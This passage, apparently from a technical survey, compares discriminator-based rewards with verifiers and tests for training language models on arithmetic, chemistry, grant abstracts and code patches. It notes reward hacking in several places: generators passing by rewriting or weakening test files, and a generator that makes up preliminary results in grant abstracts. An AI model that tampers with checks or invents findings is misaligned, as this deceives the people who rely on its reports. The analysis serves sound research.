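At first, even the ideal discriminator scores a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Once the lengths match, its score depends only on correctness, while a discriminator that detects only length gives no further training signal. Whether training rewards correctness or only surface style therefore depends on what a real discriminator can detect and on whether training continues long enough for the easy cues to disappear.

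### Reinforced Adversarial Learning

The most direct test comes from Edison Scientific. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). The generator writes out its reasoning and then a final answer. The discriminator is a separate language model that receives the prompt and the final answer but not the reasoning. It writes no reasoning of its own and returns a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. Its probability for A is the score $D$.

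Each round of training has four steps:

1. The generator writes a group of answers to each prompt, usually eight.
2. A program checks their format. A malformed output gets a reward of zero, and the discriminator doesn't train on it, because stray reasoning in the answer would reveal where it came from.
3. Every other answer gets $D$ as its reward. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages and updates the generator on the reasoning as well as the answer.
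4. The discriminator trains on the reference answers and the well-formed generated ones, using the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier.

After a warm-up, the algorithm skips the fourth step whenever the discriminator's recent accuracy is above 90% for multiplication or 75% for the other tasks. This is meant to stop the discriminator from becoming so accurate that it rejects everything the generator writes. A KL penalty also keeps the generator close to its starting point.

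The discriminator never receives any reasoning, so the references need only contain questions and final answers. The generator has to learn what reasoning leads to answers that score well, as it does when a verifier supplies the reward.

### Three tasks with a hidden verifier

In the simplest task, the generator multiplies two four-digit numbers. In another, it converts a SMILES string, a text description of a molecule's structure, into a chemical formula. The string for ethanol is CCO and its formula is C2H6O, so the generator has to work out how many hydrogen atoms the string leaves out.

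The remaining task, Countdown-Code, comes from Damani and colleagues. The generator receives three or four integers, a target number and two short Python files, one for the solution and one containing the test. In the solution file, it must replace a placeholder with an arithmetic expression that uses every integer exactly once and reaches the target using addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. For the integers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 22, `3*5 + 7` would work. The generator returns both files, so it could also pass by rewriting the test.

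OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote the reference solutions, and Bou and colleagues kept only the valid ones that did not change the test. The discriminator receives the expression and a note on whether the test file changed. The generator seldom tampered with the test in these experiments. Damani and colleagues found more tampering, but they had first trained their generator on examples of cheating.

All the models belong to the open Qwen3 family. The generators have 0.6 billion parameters for multiplication, 1.7 billion for Countdown-Code and 8 billion for the chemistry task. The table shows scores on 800 held-out problems per task, with the discriminator's size in brackets:

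| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | SMILES-to-formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Verifier | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Verifier multiplied by discriminator | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, discriminator the size of the generator | 0.861 (0.6B) | 0.718 (1.7B) | 0.773 (8B) |
| RAL, larger discriminator | 0.949 (4B) | 0.878 (32B) | 0.816 (32B) |

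The Countdown-Code figures are average rewards from the verifier, which gives 1 to a program that passes the test and 0.2 to one that fails but that Python can parse. The other figures are shares of correct answers.

These results are hard to explain by surface cues. For example, the product of 1,234 and 5,678 is 7,006,652. A generator that had learned only to write seven digits, starting with 7 and ending with 2, would pass several simple checks but almost always be wrong. To get 95% of products exactly right, the generator needed a reward that also depended on the middle digits.

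The claim that RAL exceeds training with a verifier is weaker. The differences are one point on multiplication and two on Countdown-Code, and the 95% intervals overlap. Bou and colleagues also trained RAL for longer, because the discriminator has to learn the reward while the generator is learning the task. On Countdown-Code, the run with the 32B discriminator took about 4,000 steps to overtake the verifier. They tested each model at intervals and reported its best score, so a longer run had more chances to get a high score by luck. A fair conclusion is that RAL matched the verifier on these two tasks.

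Supervised fine-tuning fails at multiplication because it trains the generator to write the product without intermediate steps, which a small model can't do. In the chemistry task, where reasoning seems to matter less, it beats every reinforcement learning method by a wide margin, so a developer with 18,000 reference formulas would do best to fine-tune on them.

It is also somewhat unclear how much the discriminators learned from the examples, because some prompts describe what makes an answer correct. The multiplication prompt describes class A as "exact-product reference", and the Countdown-Code prompt lists the rules for a valid solution. A pretrained model that can already multiply or evaluate an expression might then need to learn only that it should use this ability. The chemistry prompt doesn't define a correct answer beyond repeating the question, so the chemistry task provides the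 clearest evidence that examples alone can direct a discriminator towards correctness.

### Why graded scores can beat binary rewards

In the chemistry task, RAL leads the verifier by 14 points. If the generator solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight answers in a GRPO group are wrong with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%. A verifier then gives every answer the same reward in about two-thirds of groups, so those groups produce no update.

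A discriminator can still rank the wrong answers. Suppose the generator writes four formulas for ethanol (C2H6O), and a discriminator gives higher scores to those with fewer atoms wrong:

| Formula | Atoms wrong | Verifier's reward | Discriminator's score | Advantage from the discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2H5O | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | +1.34 |
| C2H4O | 2 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.45 |
| C3H8O | 3 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.45 |
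| C6H6 | 5 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.34 |

The update favours the reasoning that counted the carbon and oxygen atoms correctly, which may later lead to correct answers. Bou and colleagues report that RAL produced nonzero advantages in substantially more groups than the verifier did. In all three tasks, answers with smaller errors tended to score higher, especially with larger discriminators.

An ideal discriminator would not have this advantage. The references in the chemistry task are always correct and each molecule has one formula, so the density ratio of every wrong answer is zero. If the generator gives the correct formula with probability $q$, the ideal discriminator scores that formula $1/(1+q)$. A group would then contain at most two different scores, and GRPO's normalisation would turn them into exactly the verifier's advantages. The extra signal arises because a real discriminator can't quite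 tell a near miss from a correct answer. How much this helps depends on the task. A formula with one hydrogen too few probably came from mostly sound reasoning, but a Countdown expression that gives 23 instead of 24 may have nothing in common with a solution.

Grading near misses probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because the run that multiplied the two rewards also beat the verifier run, by 10 points. The multiplied reward is zero for every wrong formula, so it can't rank near misses. Among correct answers to the same question, the discriminator's score can differ only if the generator writes the formula in different ways. By the argument above, this run should have learned in much the same way as the verifier run. Part of RAL's lead may therefore come from chance variation between training runs. The published intervals don't cover that variation, since they are about as wide as sampling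 800 test problems would alone produce.

### Abstracts that pass as real

RAL is meant for tasks that have no verifier. In one experiment on such a task, Bou and colleagues asked the generator for a plausible research abstract without naming a field, and used only biomedical abstracts as references. Almost all of the generator's output became biomedical, and its variety fell at first but then recovered. When a frozen LLM judge provided the reward instead, the generator wrote almost only about oysters and microplastics. The discriminator can evidently convey the references' subject matter as well as their format.

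The most ambitious experiment used grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The generator, with 32 billion parameters, received the title of a proposal and wrote the abstract. The references were about 20,000 abstracts of grants funded in the 2026 fiscal year, and the discriminator had 235 billion parameters. For evaluation, people with a biomedical PhD or working towards one saw the title with a real and a generated abstract and had to pick out the generated one. Five LLM judges did the same. The table shows how often they chose wrongly, so 50% means that they could not tell the difference:

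| Source of the generated abstract | People fooled | LLM judges fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Generator before training | 44% | at most 4% |
| Generator after RAL | 55% | 35% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | not tested | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The figures for people after RAL have a margin of error of about nine points, so the rise from 44% to 55% is uncertain. The generator already fooled people close to half the time before RAL, which left little room for improvement on this measure. The LLM judges' results show a much clearer change, but these judges still picked out the trained generator's abstracts 65% of the time, so the abstracts still differ from the references in ways that human readers apparently missed.

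Neither group assessed the quality of the proposed research. The most capable models fooled people least, which suggests that readers were reacting to a recognisable writing style and not to weak science. Bou and colleagues did read a subset of the abstracts, and they describe hypotheses, aims that test them and experiments that address alternative explanations. These structural qualities fit the hope that a discriminator can move on from style to deeper properties, but the reading was informal.

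A more basic problem is that the discriminator receives only the title and abstract, and nothing in either would distinguish a real finding from a plausible invention. In one published example, the trained generator was given only a title about nanomedicine for acute kidney injury. It described a treatment that "our preliminary studies" had shown to work in mice, better than the most advanced drug in clinical development, but there were no such studies. Real abstracts often report preliminary results, so claiming some makes an abstract more typical, and training therefore encourages the generator to make up results.

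A larger discriminator wouldn't solve this, because its input lacks the necessary information. The prompt and answer are enough to determine whether an answer in the multiplication task is correct, but for a grant abstract they determine only whether it is consistent, relevant and written in the usual way. Bou and colleagues propose giving both models the real research results as a next step, which would let the discriminator compare the claims with the evidence.

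### Pairwise verdicts with ties

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes an earlier method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), in which the discriminator compares the generated answer with a reference answer. The discriminator sees the question and both answers but isn't told which is the reference. It reasons in words, then names the better answer or declares a tie. The same language model is both generator and discriminator, and it is trained in both roles with reinforcement learning.

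On the mathematics tasks, the rewards are as follows:

| Verdict | Discriminator's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The reference is better | 1 | 0 |
| The generated answer is better | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The discriminator does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure which answer is the reference. Ties matter most when both answers are correct, because the discriminator would otherwise have to guess, and the generator's reward would randomly be 0 or 1 instead of a steady 0.6. The discriminator eventually declared a tie for about 70% of pairs.

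Cai and colleagues tested RARO on a version of Countdown in which four integers have to make 24, and on DeepMath, a collection of varied mathematics problems. The generators came from the Qwen2.5 family. The last column of the table divides RARO's gain over the untrained model by the verifier's gain:

| Task and generator | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Verifier | Share of the verifier's gain |
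|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% | 94% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% | 55% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% | 59% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% | 60% |

RARO beats supervised fine-tuning but falls short of the verifier in every row. The gap is small on Countdown, where finding an expression takes a search but checking one takes a few sums. It is much larger on DeepMath, where the discriminator often has to solve the problem to know which answer is right. In one published example, the discriminator works through a double integral and then picks the answer that matches its own. Since the same model is both generator and discriminator, problems that are too hard for the generator will often be too hard for the discriminator.

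Cai and colleagues also removed parts of the method and retrained the 1.5B model on DeepMath:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for generator and discriminator | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| One answer at a time instead of pairs | 36.9% |
| Discriminator doesn't reason | 35.9% |
| Discriminator doesn't train on earlier answers | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about two points, so the order of these versions is uncertain, but the last three are clearly worse than the full method and no better than supervised fine-tuning. The discriminator that didn't reason ended up labeling every comparison a tie, so every answer earned a reward of 0.6 and GRPO had no differences to learn from.

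RAL works without reasoning or pairs, which seems to contradict these results. One explanation is that RAL's best discriminators are several times larger than the generator and may be able to check a short answer in a single pass. The form of the reward could also matter. When RARO's discriminator examined single answers, the generator's reward was a sampled verdict of 0 or 1, so an answer with a 60% chance of passing sometimes received 1 and sometimes 0. RAL uses the probability itself as the reward, so such an answer always receives 0.6.

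The best evidence that RARO's discriminator judges correctness comes from using it after training to pick one of 16 answers. The discriminator compared the answers two at a time in a knockout tournament, with four verdicts per pair. All 16 answers came from the generator, so signs of authorship couldn't help it choose. The tournament raised accuracy on DeepMath from 41.6% to 53.6% for the 1.5B model, from 47.5% to 57.9% for the 3B model and from 57.8% to 68.4% for the 7B model.

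Cai and colleagues also trained models to write poems. The references were published poems, and GPT-5 compared each generated poem with the original. The 7B model won 25.0% of these comparisons after RARO and 5.9% after supervised fine-tuning. As with the grant abstracts, these results cannot separate better writing from a style that the LLM judge tends to choose.

### Credit assignment in long answers

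RAL and RARO score only the final answer, so thousands of tokens of reasoning get the same advantage as the answer. Working out which parts deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as the output gets longer. If a solution has 50 steps, each independently right with the same probability, and the score is the proportion that are right, then each step accounts for 2% of the variance in the score, and the other 98% is noise for learning about that step.

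A discriminator may also score a long text badly. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, report that judging a whole reasoning trace at once often gave unreliable results. They suspect that traces of thousands of tokens are too long and intricate for a language model to evaluate faithfully. Scoring smaller parts is the obvious remedy for both problems.

#### Scores for every token

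*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts AIRL to written reasoning. Its reference solutions include the reasoning as well as the answer, and its discriminator can score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one.

Fanconi and colleagues also changed the labels. They argue that labelling all references positive and all generated traces negative would teach the discriminator to recognise style. Their positive set therefore also includes generated traces that reach the same answer as the reference. The negative set contains generated traces that reach a different answer and copies of the references with errors inserted. Many verifiers also compare an answer with a known one, so this discriminator is partly a learned verifier, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as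 free of external verifiers.

Their test of the labels bears directly on style and correctness. They trained a generator with 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 50% is chance:

| Labels | Generator's accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Reference or generated | 31% | 62% |
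| Answer agrees with the reference or not | 56% | 77% |
| The same, plus references with altered arithmetic signs | 56% | 85% |

When the labels recorded only the source, the discriminator learned little about correctness, and its score had a correlation of only 0.18 with it. This result is the clearest support for the pessimistic expectation. The discriminator had a long trace full of stylistic cues, was no larger than the generator and trained for only a few hundred steps. The correlation with correctness rose to 0.47 with labels based on the answer and to 0.54 with all the inserted errors. The inserted errors also reduced the score's correlation with format from 0.28 to 0.11.

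The results for finer scores are disappointing. On GSM8K, the larger generators reached these accuracies:

| Generator | Supervised fine-tuning | Score at the last token | Every 15 tokens | Every token | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 78.8% | 38.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 67.6% | 64.6% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 87.8% | 89.6% | 91.6% |

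The single score was also usually the best choice on the other two datasets, which cover medicine and many academic subjects. The gains over supervised fine-tuning were smaller there, and the Llama model did worse than fine-tuning on both. The verifier gave the highest accuracy in all nine combinations of generator and dataset.

In these experiments, the method averages a trace's token scores, compares the averages within the group and gives every token of the trace the same advantage. Scoring each token therefore adds many noisy judgements to the average without directing the update to any particular step. Because the method discards the locations of errors, the experiments don't show that locating them is useless for training.

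Drops in the token scores do help locate errors. Fanconi and colleagues took correct solutions, altered one number or arithmetic sign in each, and looked for the sharpest drop in the scores. For the Llama model, the drop was within one token of the error in 65.8% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. For the other two models, the figures were 47.6% and 62.0%. The test favoured the discriminator, which had been trained on references with the same kinds of inserted error.

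#### Scores for slices of reasoning

Liu and colleagues divide the reasoning into slices, each a logical unit of up to about 320 tokens. The discriminator marks each slice as sound or unsound, and the reward is the proportion of sound slices, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. Two wrong solutions, one with three sound slices out of four and the other with one out of four, earn 0.75 and 0.25, whereas a verifier would give both zero.

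The discriminator first learns to imitate judgements of soundness from one of OpenAI's models. During joint training, it is rewarded for telling reference slices from generated ones and for giving marks that agree with whether the final answer was correct. Of these three tasks, only telling the slices apart is usual for a discriminator, and the main experiments use a verifier throughout.

The generator in the following table is a 7B reasoning model, and the discriminator has 1.5 billion parameters. AIME is a mathematics competition for school students:

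| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| Verifier only | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| Verifier and a frozen model that has not learned to judge slices | 56.7% | 40.4% |
| Verifier and frozen discriminator | 58.6% | 42.0% |
| Verifier and discriminator co-trained on answer agreement | 59.4% | 42.8% |
| Verifier and discriminator co-trained on source | 60.2% | 43.3% |
| Verifier and discriminator co-trained on both | 61.3% | 44.3% |

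The total gain on AIME 2024 is 7.3 points. Training with the verifier alone provides 2.3 of them, the frozen discriminator adds another 2.3, and co-training adds the remaining 2.7. Co-training on the source of a slice helped slightly more than co-training on the correctness of the answer, so learning to recognise references can help reasoning when the discriminator already has some ability to judge soundness.

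In a shorter experiment, Liu and colleagues dropped the reward for the final answer, leaving the discriminator's marks as the generator's only reward. The generator stopped after three slices. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 57.7%, compared with 56.3% for the verifier alone, and training took 6 hours instead of 16. However, the discriminator's own training had still begun with another model's judgements of soundness.

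They also used the same framework to teach style deliberately. They trained the discriminator to tell reasoning by Google's Gemini from reasoning by DeepSeek's model, then used it to train the generator. Human experts could tell the generator's reasoning from Gemini's 82.3% of the time before training and 55.9% afterwards. The generator therefore learns style when the two sets of reasoning differ mainly in style.

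Scoring slices has its own drawbacks. A solution with one fatal error in 20 slices still gets 0.95 from the discriminator, so rejecting it depends mostly on the final-answer reward. If the discriminator examines a slice without the earlier ones, it also can't detect a contradiction between two slices that are each sound on their own. The score is then a sum over separate parts, with the same limitation as PatchGAN's. The method also averages the slice scores before GRPO uses them, so an unsound slice gets the same advantage as the sound ones, a limitation it shares with Fanconi and colleagues' token scores.

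### When the score tracks correctness

Discriminators have succeeded as the only reward mostly on tasks with constrained answers. A number or a formula leaves almost no room for style, and the prompt contains everything needed to check it. Bou and colleagues' references were also always correct, so correctness distinguishes them from the generator's outputs until the generator has mastered the task. Countdown-Code is a little less constrained, because `3*5 + 7` and `7 + 5*3` are both right and GPT-5.5 may write one more often than the other. The discriminator's accuracy on that task stayed above chance to the end, possibly because it had learned such patterns.

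The discriminator's size also matters. On Countdown-Code, replacing the 1.7B discriminator with a 32B one raised the score from 0.718 to 0.878, and runs with the smaller discriminators levelled off or got worse. Chi and colleagues found the opposite in chat, where a larger discriminator made their 3B generator worse. RAL's rule of skipping updates when the discriminator gets too accurate may explain the difference. The 32B discriminator has 19 times as many parameters as the generator it trained, so some of the improvement could come from knowledge the larger model already had. Bou and colleagues didn't compare RAL with a simpler way of using that knowledge, such as fine-tuning the generator on the 32B model's worked solutions.

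The effect of training time is harder to isolate. RAL needed thousands of steps to match a verifier, while Fanconi and colleagues stopped after 400 and found that a discriminator trained on source labels mostly learned something other than correctness. But their discriminator also received the full reasoning and was much smaller than RAL's best ones. Training RAL's large discriminator on both the reasoning and the answer, for as many steps as RAL used, would show whether the surface cues in a long text eventually stop being useful to the discriminator or whether it can keep relying on them indefinitely.

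## Discriminators alongside tests and other verifiers, chiefly for code

Developers who train models to write code can usually run tests, so a discriminator seldom has to be the only reward. It can cover some of what the tests miss, and the tests catch programs that look right but fail.

### What tests leave open

Tests check a program only on the inputs that someone chose, so they can miss faults such as the mixed units in the velocity program. Common benchmarks have similar gaps. *CodeMidas* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, cites two studies that found them. EvalPlus added tests to existing suites and exposed incorrect programs that the original suites had passed. PatchDiff found incorrect patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench. (A patch is a set of changes to existing code, and SWE-bench asks models for patches that resolve real issues reported on GitHub.)

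Tests also place no limit on how much a model changes. A model asked to fix one faulty line can rewrite the whole function, which a programmer then has to review. If the model can edit the test files, it can pass by weakening the tests, as in Countdown-Code.

Some tests also reject correct work. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-RM* that tests taken from real repositories are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue.

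A model that reads the whole program could notice conflicting units, a needless rewrite or an altered test, if its input includes the original code and the test files. But it has to work out what the code does without running it. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) gave language models a generated patch, the reference patch and the tests, and asked whether the two patches were equivalent. With a single call and no exploration of the repository, the models were right 80% to 87% of the time. Errors remained with a more careful procedure, and one of the main causes was that the model assumed what a function did without tracing it. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) adds that scores obtained without running the code can depend on stylistic patterns that don't affect whether it works.

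### Learned verifiers for software patches

Most models that score patches without running them are learned verifiers and not discriminators, because their labels record whether a patch passed its tests and not who wrote it. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, trained one as follows:

1. A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, attempts many issues.
2. Tests label each attempt as correct or incorrect.
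3. A 14-billion-parameter language model receives the issue, the patch and the agent's trajectory, which contains its thoughts, its commands and their output. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer YES or NO.
4. For a new patch, the score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

A model trained on patches labelled by tests can score patches that have no tests, but any wrong patch that passed its tests became a positive example in the training data. A discriminator avoids this problem because its labels don't depend on tests.

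Researchers usually evaluate these verifiers by letting them choose one of several patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people have checked. Shum and colleagues trained a verifier with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to choose among patches from three stronger models. The table shows the share of issues resolved; the last column counts an issue if any of its candidate patches was correct:

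| Source | Candidates | One attempt | Chosen patch | Any candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain, Singh and colleagues | 26 | 34.4% | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| Shum and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 32 | 51.6% | 62.0% | not given |
| Shum and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-Max | 32 | 67.0% | 74.6% | not given |
| *LLM-as-a-Verifier* | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

Selection helps in every row, but where the ceiling is known, it achieves only a little over a quarter of the possible gain. The last row's 76.1% is the average of the three models. The best of them resolved 76.8% alone, so the judge's choices added 1.4 points, or seven issues, over using that model for everything.

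A verifier of this kind needs a context window long enough to hold the whole trajectory. When Shum and colleagues limited their verifier's input to 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of the trajectories, and the patches it chose resolved 67.4% of issues. With 256,000 tokens, it could score all of them, and the patches it chose resolved 74.4%. Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories sometimes chose worse patches when they had more candidates, because a single wrong patch with a very high score is enough to make the verifier choose wrongly.

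#### Combining a verifier with tests

Jain, Singh and colleagues also trained an agent to write new tests for each issue. They used these tests, together with the repository's existing ones, to choose among the same 26 patches:

| Method of choosing | Issues resolved | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Learned verifier | 42.8% | 28% |
| Tests | 43.7% | 31% |
| Both | 51.0% | 55% |

The combined method keeps only the patches with the highest verifier scores, discards those that break existing behaviour, and ranks the rest by the number of new tests they pass. The verifier's score breaks ties. The two signals add 8.4 and 9.3 points alone and 16.6 together, which is almost the sum, so they seem to fail on different issues.

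The paper's error analysis supports this. For most issues, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests separated the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked incorrect ones, which left many ties for the verifier to break. For a few issues, up to a tenth of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. Restricting the choice to patches that the verifier scored highly raised the result from 49.8% to 51.0%, presumably in part by limiting the effect of these misleading tests.

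The verifier had a different weakness. Jain, Singh and colleagues conclude that it relies on the agent's claims that a fix works instead of the technical merits of the patch. When it received only the patch, without the trajectory, its choices resolved 37.6% of issues instead of 42.8%. In one incorrect attempt that it accepted, its attention mechanism gave the most weight to the agent's claims that the fix worked. The five-point drop is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it seems, because a trajectory also contains the output of the commands that the agent ran, which is real evidence about the patch.

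*Satori-SWE* (2025) likewise chooses patches with a reward model and tests together, and reports 41.6% for the best of 50 candidates, compared with 35.8% for a single attempt.

Later verifiers do more reasoning or searching before they judge a patch. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about a group of patches for the same issue and identify the correct ones. The reward is the share of patches the model classifies correctly. The training data contain 14,628 patches for 2,438 issues, and about 30% of the patches pass. *Dockerless* (2026) lets the verifier search the repository with tools before it scores a patch. Earlier verifiers had to judge a patch from a fixed prompt, even when its effect depended on code elsewhere in the repository.

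#### From choosing patches to training on the score

A verifier that is good at selecting patches may still be a poor reward for reinforcement learning. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Reinforcement learning improved steadily with one and collapsed with the other. Selection only requires a verifier to rank a correct patch first, but a reward has to score every attempt sensibly, including the many that nearly work.

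The verifier that failed was worse at ranking correct attempts above incorrect ones (its AUROC was 0.095 lower) and about three times worse calibrated. When a verifier is well calibrated, 90% of the patches it scores at 0.9 are correct. Shum and colleagues recommend checking both properties before training, though their comparison can't show which one caused the collapse.

For training, they add the verifier's score $s$, which lies between 0 and 1, to a reward from the tests:

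| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The patch passes the tests | $1 + s$ |
| The patch fails the tests | $s$ |
| The agent doesn't finish | $-0.5 + s$ |

A passing patch with a score of 0.2 earns 1.2 and a failing patch with a score of 0.9 earns 0.9, so the verifier can't raise a failing patch above a passing one. But it ranks attempts that have the same test result. If all the attempts on an issue fail, their rewards still differ, so training can continue.

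| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 51.8% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Verifier | – | 20.4% | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| Both | 54.8% | 22.4% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | – | 12.0% | 21.0% | 15.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the combination resolved 15 more issues than tests alone, a gain of three percentage points. A gain this size on one benchmark could be chance, but the gains on the other benchmarks were similar. With the verifier as the only reward, the agent learned faster at first but levelled off lower, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in the verifier's scores.

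### A compiler and a discriminator

Pairing a discriminator with a check it can't override is an older idea. In *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback*, Jain, Adiole and colleagues (2023) used a compiler as the check because most existing code comes without tests. Their method, RLCF, trained small language models to complete 75,000 Java programs.

If a completed program doesn't compile, RLCF cuts it off at the first error and gives a reward of −1, so the penalty applies to the tokens up to that point. If the program compiles, a discriminator scores it and the original program separately. The reward is the hyperbolic tangent of the difference between the two scores, so it lies between −1 and 1 and is positive only when the discriminator rates the generated program as more likely to be the original.

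Neither signal was enough alone. Trained against the discriminator only, the generator wrote programs that resembled the originals but contained trivial errors. With the compiler only, it wrote nonsense that compiled. The following results are for CodeGen, a model with 350 million parameters, on basic Java problems. Each figure is the share of single attempts that succeeded:

| Training | Compiles | Passes the tests |
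|---|---|---|
| None beyond fine-tuning on the task | 60.7% | 4.5% |
| More supervised training on Java | 66.2% | 5.2% |
| Reward for compiling | 72.4% | 3.6% |
| RLCF, frozen discriminator | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| RLCF, co-trained discriminator | 71.8% | 5.1% |

Rewarding compilation alone made more programs compile but fewer of them work. RLCF avoided this, but for CodeGen it did no better than ordinary training on more Java. The gain was clearer for the 770-million-parameter CodeT5, whose pass rate rose from 4.2% to 6.3% with RLCF, compared with 4.7% with more supervised training.

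Co-training the discriminator made no clear difference for either model. Jain, Adiole and colleagues suggest that a penalty for drifting from the initial model may have kept the generator close enough to it for a frozen discriminator to remain accurate. These models were weak even for 2023, so the results matter mainly as an early demonstration that a formal check and a discriminator can each prevent the other's typical failure.

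### VARL: multiplying the test result by the score

Damani and colleagues, at MIT, use a discriminator to shape how a model passes its tests. Their method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), gives an output $y$ the reward

$$R(y) = c(y)\,D(y)$$

where $c(y)$ is 1 if the output passes the verifier and 0 otherwise, and $D(y)$ is the discriminator's score. This is a gated reward: a failing output earns nothing, however much it resembles the references, and a passing output earns more if it looks like one of them.

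The generator trains with GRPO. The discriminator starts as a copy of the same model with a classification layer and trains alone for 20 steps before the generator's first update. After that, it updates only when its accuracy on the latest outputs falls below 80%. Half its negatives are recent outputs, and half are sampled at random from all earlier ones.

All of these negatives have passed the verifier. If the discriminator also trained on failing outputs, it could do well by recognising broken programs, which the tests already reject. Using only passing outputs as negatives makes it learn how correct generated programs differ from the references.

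#### What the product rewards

Damani and colleagues state that the expected reward is the product of the generator's pass rate and its similarity to the references, with similarity averaged over all its outputs. This is true in general only if the average covers the passing outputs alone:

$$\mathbb{E}[c(y)D(y)] = \Pr(c=1)\;\mathbb{E}[D(y)\mid c=1]$$

The two versions can differ widely when one style of output passes more often than another. Suppose a generator fixes bugs either with a small edit or with a complete rewrite:

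| Kind of fix | Share of outputs | Share that pass | Discriminator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit | 40% | 25% | 0.8 |
| Rewrite | 60% | 80% | 0.2 |

The expected reward is $0.4\times0.25\times0.8 + 0.6\times0.8\times0.2 = 0.176$. The pass rate is 0.58. Multiplying it by the average score over all outputs, 0.44, gives 0.255, which is too high. Multiplying it by the average score over passing outputs, 0.303, gives the correct value of 0.176. Using the wrong average doesn't affect the training algorithm, which computes the reward for each output separately and trains the discriminator on passing outputs.

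The example also qualifies the claim that multiplication puts correctness first. A failing output never gets a higher reward than a passing one, but training responds to average rewards. A small edit earns $0.25\times0.8=0.20$ on average and a rewrite earns $0.8\times0.2=0.16$, so training at first favours small edits, even though they fail three times out of four. The generator will end up both correct and similar to the references only if it can learn to make small edits that work.

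#### Fixing bugs with small edits

It could in the main experiment on code, which used 22,000 buggy Python programs that people had submitted to programming competitions, each with tests and a human fix. The generator was Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and it was instructed not to rewrite everything. The discriminator received the problem, the buggy program and the fixed program, but not the generator's reasoning.

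VARL raised the share of test programs fixed from 50% to 65%, about the same accuracy as training on the tests alone. The generator trained on tests alone learned to rewrite programs from scratch despite its instructions, while VARL's edits closely matched the human fixes in size, measured by the number of tokens inserted or deleted. Supervised fine-tuning also kept edits small but fixed fewer programs.

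In one published example, the buggy program has two faults. It stores the result of Python's `.sort()`, which is always `None`, and it uses `^` for powers, where Python needs `**`. The fine-tuned model corrected only the power operator. The model trained on tests wrote a new program with a different formula, which was wrong. VARL's model corrected both faults and changed almost nothing else.

With the discriminator as the only reward, edits in VARL's bug-fixing run stayed small and accuracy didn't improve. The small size of the edit is visible in every reference, but the discriminator can tell whether an edit is correct only by working out what the program does. Training with RAL's discriminators did improve correctness on Countdown-Code, but the best of them was far larger than its generator, and training lasted thousands of steps, compared with about 170 in VARL's run.

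Edit size is only one aspect of a good patch, and no programmers reviewed the results. The programs were also short and self-contained. Damani and colleagues didn't run additional tests on the programs that passed, so the experiment doesn't show whether a discriminator reduces untested faults. Checking this for the velocity program would require training with tests that call the functions separately, then counting how many of the passing programs mix units.

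#### Stories that win without becoming uniform

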